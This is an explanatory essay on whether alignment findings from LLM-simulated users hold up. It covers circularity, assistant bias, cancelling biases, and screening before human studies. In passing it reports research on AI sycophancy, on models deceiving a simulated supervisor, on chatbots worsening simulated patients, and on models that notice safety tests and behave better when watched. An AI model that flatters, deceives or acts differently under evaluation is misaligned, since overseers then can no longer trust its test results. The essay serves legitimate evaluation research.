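# When alignment findings from simulated people hold despite shared biases

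## How simulated people are used to test AI systems, and why the method can be circular

A user simulator is a program that plays the part of a person using a computer system. In *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, Balog and Zhai (2025) describe the aim as imitating what a particular user might do when attempting a particular task on a particular system. Older simulators followed hand-written rules or statistical models and chose among a few actions, such as clicking a link. Researchers now often prompt a large language model, the kind of text-generating AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, because it can hold an open-ended conversation. Simulated users cost little, can repeat a test on demand, and cannot be harmed.

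That last advantage matters most in safety research, since experimenters can hardly expose depressed people to a chatbot to find out whether it makes them worse. Researchers therefore use simulators to test for sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of truth or judgement), manipulation, and over-reliance (users accepting answers they ought to check). The AI being tested is called the evaluated system. A third model, the judge, often reads the finished conversation and scores it.

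In these tests, the simulator, the evaluated system and the judge are usually built with the same technology, and sometimes they are the same model. The results apply to people only to the extent that the simulator reacts as people would. If the simulator shares the evaluated system's mistakes, those mistakes can appear in the results as findings.

### One evaluation from start to finish

*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether role-playing chatbots worsen the mental health of vulnerable users. The study used four popular characters from Character.AI, a platform where people chat with fictional personas, including a possessive demon and a domineering chief executive called Alex Volkov. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the users as patients, with three patients each for depression, delusion and psychosis. Each patient was based on a case description of the kind that cognitive therapists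 write.

Before each conversation, GPT-4o filled in a clinical questionnaire as the patient. For depression, this was the PHQ-9, which has nine questions and a total score from 0 to 27. The simulated patient and the chatbot character then talked for ten rounds while another agent watched. After the third round, this agent could change the topic, partly to provoke the chatbot into a failure. GPT-4o then filled in the questionnaire again with the chat history in view. Any increase in the score counted as a deterioration. Finally, GPT-4o took the role of a psychologist, read the cases of deterioration and named the likely causes.

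The headline figure is deterioration in more than 34.4% of simulations. That percentage is the depression average for one of the platform's two conversation styles (33 of 96 conversations) and the lowest of six such averages. The averages for delusion exceed 90%. Counting only rises of five points or more on the PHQ-9, the usual threshold for a clinically meaningful change, Qiu and colleagues list rates from 0% to 29.2%, depending on character and style.

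Software filled every role: the patient in conversation, the patient answering the questionnaire, the moderator and the psychologist. Clinicians had shaped the questionnaires and case descriptions, but the 34.4% figure was not based on any real person's mood.

Newer benchmarks use models in even more roles. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), one model drafted 809 measures of good and bad chatbot behaviour from expert sources, another wrote the scenarios, and others played the user and judged the result, over 48,540 conversations with ten systems. Human experts checked samples of the judge's verdicts, and their majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of the cases reviewed. The experts also rated whether sampled conversations were plausible, which is an easier test to pass than whether a real teenager would have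 said those things.

### Three degrees of circularity

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes circularity as a loop in which the evaluator's assumptions and the system's design reinforce each other. In its plainest example, twelve search systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 when the same language-model procedure both ranked the search results and graded them. Human graders gave those systems between 0.68 and 0.72.

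With simulated users the tightest loop arises when simulator and evaluated system are one model. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had Claude Opus 4.6 play users who argued one side or the other of 38 contested topics, and counted an assistant as sycophantic on a topic if it ended up on whichever side the user took. Opus 4.6 was also one of the 13 assistants tested. It scored 36.8% when the user argued, against a median of 78.9%. Suppose there is an argument that would move Opus but that Opus never thinks of. As the user it will not try that argument, as the assistant it will stand firm, and the benchmark will record firmness. A human user might hit on the argument in the second message. The error can also run the other way, if the model overrates some weak argument and so both makes it and yields to it. (The judge,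 Qwen3.5-397B, graded itself too and came out at 92.1%, so that row at least shows no sign of a judge going easy on itself.)

The connection is looser when the simulator and the evaluated system come from the same developer's model family, or when one has learned from the other's output. The lowest score in the same table, 7.9%, belongs to Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the simulator's developer. The table can't show whether Haiku scored low because it tends to hold its position, as it may since it often argued back, or because its training may have included arguments in the style the simulator produces.

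Experiments on judges make the second explanation worth taking seriously. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favour models trained on text from a related model. The average bias was 23.6% when the judge itself had written the training text, 8.9% when another model from the same series had, and 2.8% when the writer came from a different series in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favoured candidates from their own family even when none of the text was their own. Controlling for how probable the wording was under each judge model removed about three fifths of the effect, which suggests that judges favour related models partly because their wording is more familiar. Simulated users may well favour bad advice from a related model for the same reason, though neither experiment tested users.

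Testing can also be circular when a system is trained and tested on the same kind of simulated people. Qiu and colleagues built a safeguard that sits between the chatbot and the patient, improved it with feedback from conversations in which simulated patients got worse, and tested it in the same pipeline of simulated patients. Clinically significant worsening fell to zero in both settings. Some of that improvement may be real protection, but some may come from the safeguard learning what makes the patients simulated by GPT-4o get worse.

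The usual remedy is to use models from different suppliers. *AutoSim* (2026), a simulator for conversational search, uses a judge and a text generator from different model families. This does not address the loosest form of circularity, in which unrelated models make the same errors. Suppose that one company's assistant states a false answer with great confidence because its training rewarded confident answers. A second company's simulator, with similar training, treats confidence as a sign of correctness and accepts the answer, and a third company's judge finds no problem with the exchange. Three models that appear independent have then made the same mistake. Some evidence supports this concern. In simulated opinion surveys, *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) traced 58% of the variance in error to a component shared by six simulators from four families.

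### Assistant bias

The best-documented shared error is that simulated users behave like assistants. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this tendency assistant bias. The simulators cooperate and pursue the goal of the task, with little of the frustration or disengagement that real users show. If a simulator stays to the end of a conversation that a confused or distrustful person would have abandoned, the test overstates the system's success.

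Jeong and colleagues tested whether models can predict when people will leave a conversation. They took 735 real eight-turn conversations, sampled to cover different ways users disengage, and asked models after each turn whether the user would now quit. GPT 5.4 predicted a departure in 26.0% of the conversations and Gemini 3 Flash in 59.4%, but neither identified the right turn more than 10.7% of the time. Predicting when people give up is only part of what a simulator has to do.

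The researchers also looked for the bias inside the model. They had a model describe the same dialogue from the user's side and from the assistant's, then subtracted its average internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) for the assistant's side from those for the user's. They call the resulting direction the user role vector. Adding it during generation made messages shorter and more casual, and it raised predicted departures in the small model Qwen 3.5 9B from 48.4% to 66.8%. At that strength the model often quit far too early. In simulated maths tutoring, adding the vector also exaggerated the behaviour that the prompt had asked for, by 17.9 percentage points on average relative to real users. The bias can therefore be located in the network, but adjusting it has not yet produced a well-calibrated simulated person.

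In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), simulated users disclosed more about themselves, gave more positive feedback and were easier to satisfy than real users. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists sycophancy among the main obstacles to simulating people, and cites a finding that GPT-4 trusts other players in economic games more than humans do.

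The resulting error fairly clearly makes the system look too good in tests of competence, but its direction is hard to predict in tests of harm. An obliging simulated user may follow manipulative advice that a person would ignore, or stay calm through an exchange that would leave a person distraught.

### What a system does, and what it does to people

How much this matters depends on what the result measures. Some findings concern the evaluated system's behavior, such as whether it flattered, lied or dropped a correct answer under pressure. The simulator prompts that behavior, but its reaction isn't part of the measurement. *FIGS* (2026), a sycophancy benchmark, tested assistants with three different simulators and found each assistant's sycophancy rate nearly unchanged, at 38–42% for one, 67–72% for another and 57–64% for the third. A second measure in the benchmark did change with the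 simulator, so the choice of simulator can still affect findings of this kind. All three simulators were also language models, so swapping them cannot reveal a way of provoking sycophancy that only humans use.

Other findings concern a change in a person. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative dialogues, human participants rated their belief in a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. If a simulator replaced them, the result would consist entirely of the simulator's reaction. Findings about over-reliance also belong in this group. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy research, which studies how the model responds when the user disagrees, from its own subject, which is how the user responds when the model disagrees.

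Claims about models and claims about people often appear in the same table. *LH-Deception* (2025) lists how often each model deceived a simulated supervisor, alongside that supervisor's trust, comfort and satisfaction. The deception rates describe the models. The supervisor's ratings describe people only if somebody has shown that human supervisors respond the same way, a condition that *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) attaches to every claim about people. ImpactBench scores only what the assistant did, not its effect on people. The 34.4% in *EmoAgent* is entirely a claim about people.

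### Levels, contrasts and rankings

A result can also be a stronger or weaker claim. A level is an absolute quantity, such as the share of users who rely on an answer. A contrast is the difference between two levels. A ranking gives only the order of the levels. In a human study called Rel-A.I., people saw the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the matter up. When the AI sounded certain, they relied on it 90.1% of the time for college mathematics and 83.3% for law. The contrast between these two levels is 6.8 points, and mathematics ranks first.

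Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, reran that study with simulators. One simulator's results put the conditions in much the same order as the human results, but its levels were off by 30.9 points on average. Wang and Hu point out that the order is enough for screening, which means choosing what to test on humans next. Replacing the human study would also require accurate baselines and differences between conditions.

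The evidence required also depends on whether the research is confirmatory or exploratory. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes confirmatory research as starting from a theory that implies a hypothesis and testing that hypothesis, normally with statistical guarantees about error. Exploratory research searches a wide space of possible hypotheses for ones worth testing. For example, researchers might use simulated people to pick six prompts out of forty for a human trial, which is exploratory, or to conclude that one chatbot misleads more users than another, which is confirmatory. A wrong answer has more serious consequences in the confirmatory case.

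### Four ways to be wrong

Social scientists sort the threats to such claims under four kinds of validity, and simulated people put a strain on each.

A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is meant to measure. Nogueira and colleagues call an assistant sycophantic when it sides with whoever is arguing, but an assistant that yields to a good argument on a question with good arguments on both sides would get the same label. *EmoAgent* assesses simulated patients with the PHQ-9 after ten rounds of chat, even though the questionnaire covers symptoms over the past two weeks.

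Internal validity concerns whether the supposed cause produced the effect. In a manipulation test, for example, a simulated user might rate a belief, talk to an assistant with a hidden motive, and rate the belief again with the transcript in view. The rating may change because the model simulating the user infers that stories about such assistants end in a changed mind. Anthis and colleagues mention a related weakness in which GPT-4 complies when simply told that it needs to trust the other player, though people do not. A control conversation with a harmless assistant would show how much of the shift comes from the procedure.

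A result has external validity if it carries over to other people and settings. Rel-A.I. recruited 50 people for its comparison of subjects and asked them about quiz questions. Even a simulator that matched them perfectly would not show how a nurse treats the same assistant after a month of daily use.

Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the data can support the stated difference. Wang and Hu found that, under their working assumptions, only eight of the 30 differences between subjects in the Rel-A.I. table could be distinguished from sampling noise. A simulator that matches the other 22 may be reproducing noise, and running more simulated conversations would not help because the uncertainty is in the human data.

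### Four positions

Researchers who accept that simulators are biased still disagree about what the bias rules out.

- Those who use simulators to compare systems hold that a simulator can misjudge every level and still show which system does worse, provided its error is about the same for each.
- Those who use them for exploration, Anthis and colleagues among them, hold that simulated people already serve for pilot studies, where turning up an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false alarm.
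- Advocates of calibration, the approach that Hullman and colleagues favour for confirmatory work, want a human sample alongside the simulated one, so that statistical methods can estimate the simulator's error and correct for it.
- Sceptics hold that agreement with past human data guarantees nothing about a new system or a new question, so that no claim about people stands until new human data support it.

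## The case for comparing systems: a bias equal on both sides cancels

Comparing two systems can remove a simulator's bias. If the simulator is wrong by the same amount for both, subtracting one system's figure from the other's cancels the error.

The argument predates today's simulators. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), which covers search engines and similar tools, argues that simulated users are adequate for comparing systems if they rank the systems in the same order as human users do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and found, like other studies, that the simulators were too cooperative. It still recommends simulators for "broad model comparisons", but calls for separate human evidence for any claim about real users.

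Safety researchers rely on the argument too. In Anthropic's tool *Petri* (2025), one model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the setting, and a judge scores the transcript. Anthropic calls the scores "rarely useful in absolute terms" but their relative values "generally informative". When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues took the same view of the scores in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025).

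### What subtraction removes

Let H(A) be the share of people whom system A misleads, and S(A) the share of simulated users whom it misleads. The simulated share equals the human share plus some errors:

S(A) = H(A) + c + d(A) + e(A)

Here c is the part of the simulator's error that is the same for every system, d(A) is the part peculiar to system A, and e(A) is the noise that comes from running a limited number of conversations. Write the same line for system B and subtract:

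S(A) − S(B) = [H(A) − H(B)] + [d(A) − d(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

The constant c cancels whatever its size or origin, which is why the argument appeals to people worried about circularity. They don't have to find out which habits the simulator shares with the judge or with the systems under test, as long as they believe those habits affect both sides of the comparison equally.

Random noise grows in a comparison, because two independent sets of errors add up. More conversations shrink it, and running both systems through the same scenarios usually shrinks it further. But more conversations don't reduce d(A) − d(B), so the case for comparing systems depends on that term. It must be close to zero to get the size of the difference right. Getting the order right requires much less, only that the term not outweigh the human difference in the opposite direction. An inaccurate simulator will probably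 rank two systems correctly if they are 40 points apart among people, but if they are two points apart, almost any system-specific error can reverse their order.

### A worked example

Suppose that A misleads 20% of people and B misleads 30%. Here is what four simulators would report, one of them perfect.

| Simulator's error | A | B | B minus A | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 1.50 |
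| Adds 15 points to both | 35% | 45% | 10 points | 1.29 |
| Doubles both | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.50 |
| Adds 30 points to A, 15 to B | 50% | 45% | −5 points | 0.90 |

Even the second row, which is the case the argument needs, preserves the gap between the systems but not the ratio. B misleads 50% more real people than A, but only 29% more simulated people. Doubling keeps the ratio and the order but widens the gap. In the last row, the safer system appears more dangerous. A researcher couldn't detect this from the simulated results alone, since 50% and 45% look as plausible as any other pair of numbers.

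A shared bias also may not cancel when scores are near 0% or 100%. If system A misleads 80% of people and system B misleads 90%, a simulator that tends to add 15 points will record 95% and 100%, halving the difference. One that adds 30 points will put both at 100%. At the other end, simulated people who never believe a false statement give every system a score of 0%. In the *EmoAgent* simulations of patients with delusions, both conversation styles averaged above 90%, so their averages had to be within ten points of each other, however much their effects on real patients might differ.

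### Equal mistakes can give unequal errors

A simulator that behaves the same way with both systems will not usually add the same number of points to each. Suppose real people fall for a false claim in 20% of conversations with A and 30% with B. Suppose also that, with either system, the simulated person falls for it in 90% of the conversations where a real person would and in 20% of those where a real person would not. The simulated rate is then 34% for A (18 points from the first group and 16 from the second) and 41% for B (27 and 14). The errors are 14 and 11 points, so the ten-point difference shrinks to seven.

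Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, derives this for the automatic scorers that label models' answers, showing that the same error rates give different biases when the underlying rates differ. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, starts from an equivalent formula for judges. The formula implies that the measured difference is the true difference times a multiplier, which is the judge's hit rate plus its rate of correct rejections, minus one. In the example, the multiplier is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7.

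A shrunken difference still has the right sign as long as the multiplier is above zero, which it is whenever simulated people fall for claims more often in the conversations where real people would. More generally, the order stays the same under any distortion that rises with the human rate and is the same for every system. Researchers who want only a ranking therefore don't need the constant c.

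Real simulators can shrink differences much more than that. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, compared language models' responses with human results from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of headline experiments. The raw responses recovered only 39% of the human effect. At that rate, a ten-point difference between two assistants would appear as about four points, and a team might well dismiss it.

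Economists know the problem from difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group exposed to a policy with the change in a group that was not. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that the method works despite confounding factors only if they have a constant additive effect on the average outcome. In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) prove that the required assumption holds on every scale of measurement only under a much stricter condition on the whole distribution of outcomes. For example, if a simulator doubles every rate, its error cancels when the rates are compared in logarithms but not when they are compared in percentage points. A claim that a bias cancels is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it applies to percentage points, ratios or order.

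Anthropic's reason for distrusting absolute scores fits this pattern. Petri's scores average over 111 scenario instructions, many of which don't try to draw out the behaviour being scored. If half of them could never produce deception, every model's deception rate would be halved, which preserves the order and ratios of the rates but halves the gaps between them. There is good reason to think this distortion is shared, because every model gets the same instructions. There is less reason to think the auditor's conduct affects all models equally, because the auditor adapts to each model's replies.

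Crayton also measured a case in which the errors did not cancel. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and a follow-up message either neutrally asked the model to reconsider or expressed certainty that the model knew the answer. According to the automatic scorer, expressing certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points. A separate language model labelled the same responses and found a rise of 2.3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The two measures disagreed even though the scorer performed very well overall, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.916 out of 1 in a balanced sample. They agreed more closely on two other comparisons, where one difference shrank from 11.3 points to 7.0 and the other barely changed. Because the reference labels came from a model, the study shows how far two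 automatic measures can diverge on a contrast, but not how far either is from human judgement.

In Fiedler's data, the multiplier depends on the system being graded. When Mistral Large graded biology answers from two smaller models, its multiplier was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, where its grading was hardly better than guessing. When Fiedler applied the same correction to both systems, a comparison in biology showed the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence.

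### Sixty survey questions in twelve countries

Zerhoudi used opinion surveys to measure how much of a simulator's error is constant. The human answers came from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and covered 60 questions and 12 countries, including Kenya, Japan and the United States. Six simulators answered each question repeatedly, playing randomly chosen residents of each country, and Zerhoudi averaged the six simulators' results. The study has 2,616 levels, each the share of a country that chooses a given answer, and 14,388 contrasts, each the gap between two countries on the same answer.

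Zerhoudi judged the estimates with an equivalence test, using a margin of ten percentage points fixed in advance. An ordinary significance test checks whether an error differs from zero, so a simulator looks good whenever the human sample is too small to reveal a difference. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the error is small. It puts a 95% confidence interval around the error, accounting for the limited number of both human and simulated answers. If the whole interval lies within ten points of zero, the test supports the estimate. If the whole interval lies beyond ten points, the test contradicts it, and if the interval straddles the margin, the result is inconclusive. For example, an estimate with an error of 7 points passes if the standard error is 1 point, but the result is inconclusive if the standard error is 12 points.

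The six simulators shared much of their error (58% of the variance), and 65% of that shared error was the same in every country. This constant part is the c in the algebra, and it cancels when one country's figure is subtracted from another's. The average error fell only from 19.9 points for country levels to 16.6 for contrasts between countries.

Averaging the six simulators leaves only the error they share. Subtracting one country's result from the other's removes the constant 65% of that error's variance but counts the remaining 35% twice, once from each country, which is why the error falls so little. If the remaining errors in the two countries are unrelated, 70% of the original variance survives. Errors scale with the square root of variance, so about 84% of the original error should survive, or 16.7 points, which is very near the measured value. By the same arithmetic, if less than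 half of the shared variance is constant, the contrast is less accurate in points than the levels that went into it. The constant part was 88% for the World Values Survey questions but 58% for the Pew questions, not far above the break-even point of one half.

A further experiment confirms that the constant part is real. Zerhoudi calculated the average error for each answer in seven countries, using the human data, and subtracted it from the simulated levels in the other five. The average error there fell from 19.4 points to 12.9. Corrections borrowed from unrelated questions raised it to 24.6. The gain was largest, at 12.3 points, for the third of the questions whose error had been most constant across the first seven countries, and it was only 1.9 points for the third whose error had been least constant. (The same correction leaves a contrast untouched, since subtraction has already removed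 what it would remove.)

Constant error also affects whether researchers can spot bad estimates without human data. Disagreement among simulators is a warning sign, but simulators that share an error will agree on a wrong answer. Subtraction removes part of the shared error, so disagreement should be a better warning sign for contrasts than for levels. Zerhoudi measured this by AUC, the probability that an invalid estimate shows more disagreement than a valid one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.87 for contrasts and 0.71 for levels. In a secondary analysis of average answers on ordered scales, both were lower, at 0.72 and 0.51, but the gap remained.

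Even so, the test supported only 20% of the contrasts, contradicted 32% and left 48% unresolved. With each question weighted equally, 63.7% of the resolved contrasts were invalid. Zerhoudi then tried a referral rule, which sends the 20% of contrasts with the most disagreement to human respondents and keeps the simulated answer for the rest. Of the contrasts that the rule kept and the test could resolve, 54.8% were still invalid. Disagreement is therefore useful for deciding which contrasts to check first, but the rest still need checking.

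Newer models may do better than the simulators tested, which included GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from 2024. The 63.7% figure is also not the failure rate for rankings, because the test measures the size of a contrast, and a contrast can miss by 15 points and still put the right country first. But a ten-point gap like the one between A and B would be hard to trust when the average error is 16.6 points.

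### From countries to AI systems

All of these contrasts are between populations. Zerhoudi accepts that a bias which is constant across AI systems would cancel in the same way, but adds that whether it is similar enough "must be tested". Testing matters because the simulator reads different text from each AI system at every turn, whereas in a comparison of countries it answers the same question with a different country in its instructions. If the simulator rates confident answers too highly, the more confident system will benefit more.

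Zerhoudi's only test on conversations was exploratory and used dialogues in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. All the simulators overstated engagement, and contrasts again had smaller errors than levels. The simulators overstated it so uniformly that disagreement among them could not be scored as a warning sign. In the work on *AutoSim*, by contrast, a prompted simulator overrated search results on the turns where real users found little, an error that favors the weaker search system.

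*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) shows how such an error can arise in persuasion. It uses 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in payment. At selected points, Chen gave a simulator the real conversation so far and had it write the customer's next message. A model then rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). Chen proves that any shift in the simulator that is unrelated to the outcome cancels when buyers are compared with non-buyers. A substantial difference remained, because simulated messages were rated 0.09 points higher than real ones for customers who went on to buy and 0.40 points higher for those who did not. After a sales pitch, simulated customers weighed the offer 75% of the time and real ones 45%. An agent that pitches constantly will trigger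 this error more often than a restrained one, so a comparison using simulated customers would probably favour the pushy agent by more than one using real customers.

Some models notice that they are in a safety test and behave better, so the test's error differs between systems. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro voiced suspicion of being tested much less often than recent Claude models. If noticing leads to caution, a model that recognises the user as simulated scores better than it should, and subtracting one system's score from the other's doesn't remove that advantage. Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a filter for implausible behaviour by the auditor, which together cut voiced suspicion in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Some suspicion remains, and it is harder to count when a model doesn't voice it.

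Favouritism among related models may also bias a comparison. Tests with the first version of Petri averaged over 25 pairings of auditor and judge to dilute this bias, and found slight evidence that some judges favour their own model family. Favouritism does not always decide the result. In the exercise Bowman and colleagues describe, Claude models served as both auditor and judge, yet OpenAI's o3 came out as well aligned as Anthropic's models or better.

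A comparison of recommender systems has already failed for this reason. *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (2020) used simulated preferences to check the usual practice of comparing recommenders on recorded choices. The size of the error varied between algorithms, and in the most realistic scenario the practice could not reliably distinguish an ideal recommender from one that only suggested popular items. Errors can also vary with the task. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), tests with simulated users understated AI agents' success on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderate ones, so the error would differ between two agents with different strengths.

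A shared bias is most likely to cancel when the systems are similar, such as two versions of one assistant that write in the same style and differ in a single round of training. But the effects of similar systems on people probably also differ least, so even a small leftover error can change which one scores higher.

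## The case for exploration: simulate first, then test with people

If a simulator ranks two similar assistants in the wrong order, the mistake does little harm as long as a study with people comes next. That study will correct the ranking, and the researchers will have lost some time and money. The case for exploration therefore doesn't require the shared bias to cancel or even be small, provided that nobody reports the simulated result as a finding before the human study.

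### Which data the claim rests on

Hullman and colleagues contrast two approaches, using names from Kozlowski and Evans. In validate-then-simulate, researchers compare simulated and human answers in a setting where they have both. If the answers agree well enough, the researchers run the simulator alone in related settings and treat its output as evidence about people. For example, one team showed that language models reproduce the main results of trust games, and argued that the models could therefore be used to study human trust more broadly. In simulate-then-validate, researchers first run the simulator over many possible studies, then pick the few that look promising and run those with people.

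Validate-then-simulate and simulate-then-validate both use human data, and may use the same simulator. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new medical assistant makes users over-reliant. Under validate-then-simulate, it might show that simulated users matched real ones in an older experiment with quiz questions, then have the simulated users talk to the medical assistant and report what happened. Only the simulator would connect the human data on quizzes to the claim about medicine. If the simulator and the assistant both overrate a confident tone, the procedure will not reveal it. Under simulate-then-validate, the company would use the simulated conversations to decide which of the assistant's habits to study, then count how many real users accept a wrong answer.

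The claim is then as good as the human trial. If there is no effect, a trial that tests at the usual 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of reporting one. That chance doesn't depend on where the hypothesis came from, even if the source was a circular simulator, as long as the researchers fix the hypothesis before they collect the human data and keep count of how many hypotheses they test.

Anthis and colleagues add that errors usually do less damage in exploratory studies than in confirmatory ones. They expect complete studies without human participants only after further progress. Hullman and colleagues agree that exploration carries less risk, but they warn that it may not save any effort. The 5% guarantee covers only the hypotheses tested with people, not those that researchers dropped because of the simulator's results. It also doesn't ensure that the simulator will identify any hypotheses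 worth testing.

### Screening: the record so far

Screening with simulated people is worthwhile if they react more strongly to things that affect real people than to things that don't. The best evidence on whether they do comes from published experiments that researchers have rerun with simulated participants.

In an early version of one of the largest such exercises, Cui, Li and Zhou had GPT-4 rerun 154 psychology experiments. According to the summary in *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. The version published in 2025 covers 156 studies from psychology and management. Hullman and colleagues report that simulated participants reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were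 not significant in people. For studies on sensitive subjects such as race and gender, the replication rate for main effects dropped from 77% to 42%.

If both of those upper figures held for one model, a significant simulated result would carry almost no information about whether people show the effect. The true picture may be better, because the figures may come from different models and some of the human null results are probably real effects that a small sample missed. Simulated participants tend to exaggerate effects and vary less than people do, and both tendencies make significant results more likely. It also costs almost nothing to add another thousand simulated participants, and with enough of them any bias becomes statistically significant.

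Ranking candidates by the size of the simulated effect avoids this trap, and the evidence for this approach is better. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond to each experiment's messages, then compared the simulated responses across conditions to estimate the effects. Over 476 effects, the simulated and real values correlated at 0.85.

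*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026), in the version published in *Nature* in July 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants and reports that GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation between simulated and real effects stayed high for studies that were not public before GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of published results can't fully explain the accuracy. But the simulated effects were about twice as large as the real ones, as the economist Steve Bickley (2026) notes in a commentary. Human forecasters overestimate effects in the same way, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* (2026), an article in the German newspaper taz.

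Inflated effects don't change a ranking if the inflation is even. But a correlation of 0.85 probably overstates how useful the simulator is for screening. The 70 experiments covered different subjects, so part of that correlation can come from distinguishing kinds of message that usually work from kinds that usually don't. A safety team choosing among forty variants of one prompt has a task closer to a megastudy, a large experiment that tests many treatments side by side. Ashokkumar and colleagues also examined 15 megastudies with 606 effects. The correlations were lower, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts, so a team that would otherwise poll experts may lose little by using a model.

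It is still unclear how fine a ranking the simulator can support. Hullman and colleagues warn that simulated rankings are coarser than they look, and that only comparison with human results can show how much coarser. In one set of four experiments they cite, the simulation got the sign right for 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller effects.

Later comparisons broadly agree with these results. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review, describes a replication with over 19,000 personas run on Claude 3.5. It reproduced 76% of main effects and 68% of all effects from 45 studies of media psychology and communication, which are about the closest this literature comes to the influence of chatbots. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) covered experiments in real settings rather than surveys, and reached about 78% accuracy across 276 of them,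 according to *The AI interviewer*. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), eleven models repeated nine laboratory experiments from operations management. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reproduced three, and one with 72 billion reproduced seven. The models most often failed to reproduce an experiment on how waiting time affects purchases, perhaps because simulated participants never have to wait.

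Larger models and further training both seem to improve simulations. Anthis and colleagues list correlations, adjusted for measurement error, of 91% for GPT-4, 84% for lay forecasters, and 25% and −9% for two versions of the older GPT-3. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 past experiments, and their best model's predictions for unseen studies came 36% closer to the human distributions. The general-purpose models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, so today's may well do better.

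Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that digital twins, which imitate particular people, don't yet replicate those people's views. That matters less for screening, which needs only average reactions. A more serious limitation is that these experiments mostly measured reactions to a fixed message or task, whereas safety researchers want to know how an assistant affects someone over a whole conversation.

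### Two hundred candidate behaviours

Suppose a team has listed 200 behaviours of an assistant, such as praising a plan before criticising it or stating a guess as a fact, and that 20 of them would harm users. The simulator flags 70% of the harmful behaviours (its sensitivity) and passes 80% of the harmless ones (its specificity). It therefore flags 50 behaviours, 14 harmful and 36 harmless, and passes the other 150, six of which are harmful.

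The team now runs 50 human tests instead of 200, and 28% of the behaviours it tests are harmful, compared with 10% of the original list. The human findings also become more trustworthy. If each human test has 80% power (the chance of detecting a real effect) and a 5% false positive rate, testing all 200 behaviours would produce 16 true discoveries and 9 false ones, so only 64% of the discoveries would be real. Testing the flagged 50 would produce about 11 true discoveries and 2 false ones, so 86% would be real.

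| How the team picks behaviours | Human tests | Harmful ones tested | Harmful ones missed | Harmful share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50 | 5 | 15 | 10% |
| Sensitivity 70%, specificity 80% | 50 | 14 | 6 | 28% |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 60% | 90 | 18 | 2 | 20% |
| Sensitivity 81%, specificity 17% | 166 | 16 | 4 | 10% |

The bottom row treats the highest figures from Cui and colleagues as if they described a single screen that flags every significant simulated result. That screen would save 34 tests, but its selections would be no better than random.

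Ranking behaviours by the size of their simulated effects works better. If simulated and human effects follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.85, the 50 behaviours out of 200 with the largest simulated effects will include about 91% of the 20 with the largest human effects. If the correlation is 0.5, roughly the figure Hullman and colleagues give for Cui's study, the top 50 will include about 59%. The 70% in the example is therefore a fair guess for a simulator whose correlation is between these two.

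The team has to run 36 human tests on the false alarms, but those tests expose nearly all of them. The six misses are worse, because nobody tests them on people. If the team fixes the problems that human tests confirmed and then releases the assistant, it has relied on the simulator alone for the 150 behaviours that weren't flagged. It has used simulate-then-validate for the flagged behaviours but validate-then-simulate for the rest, quite possibly without having validated the simulator.

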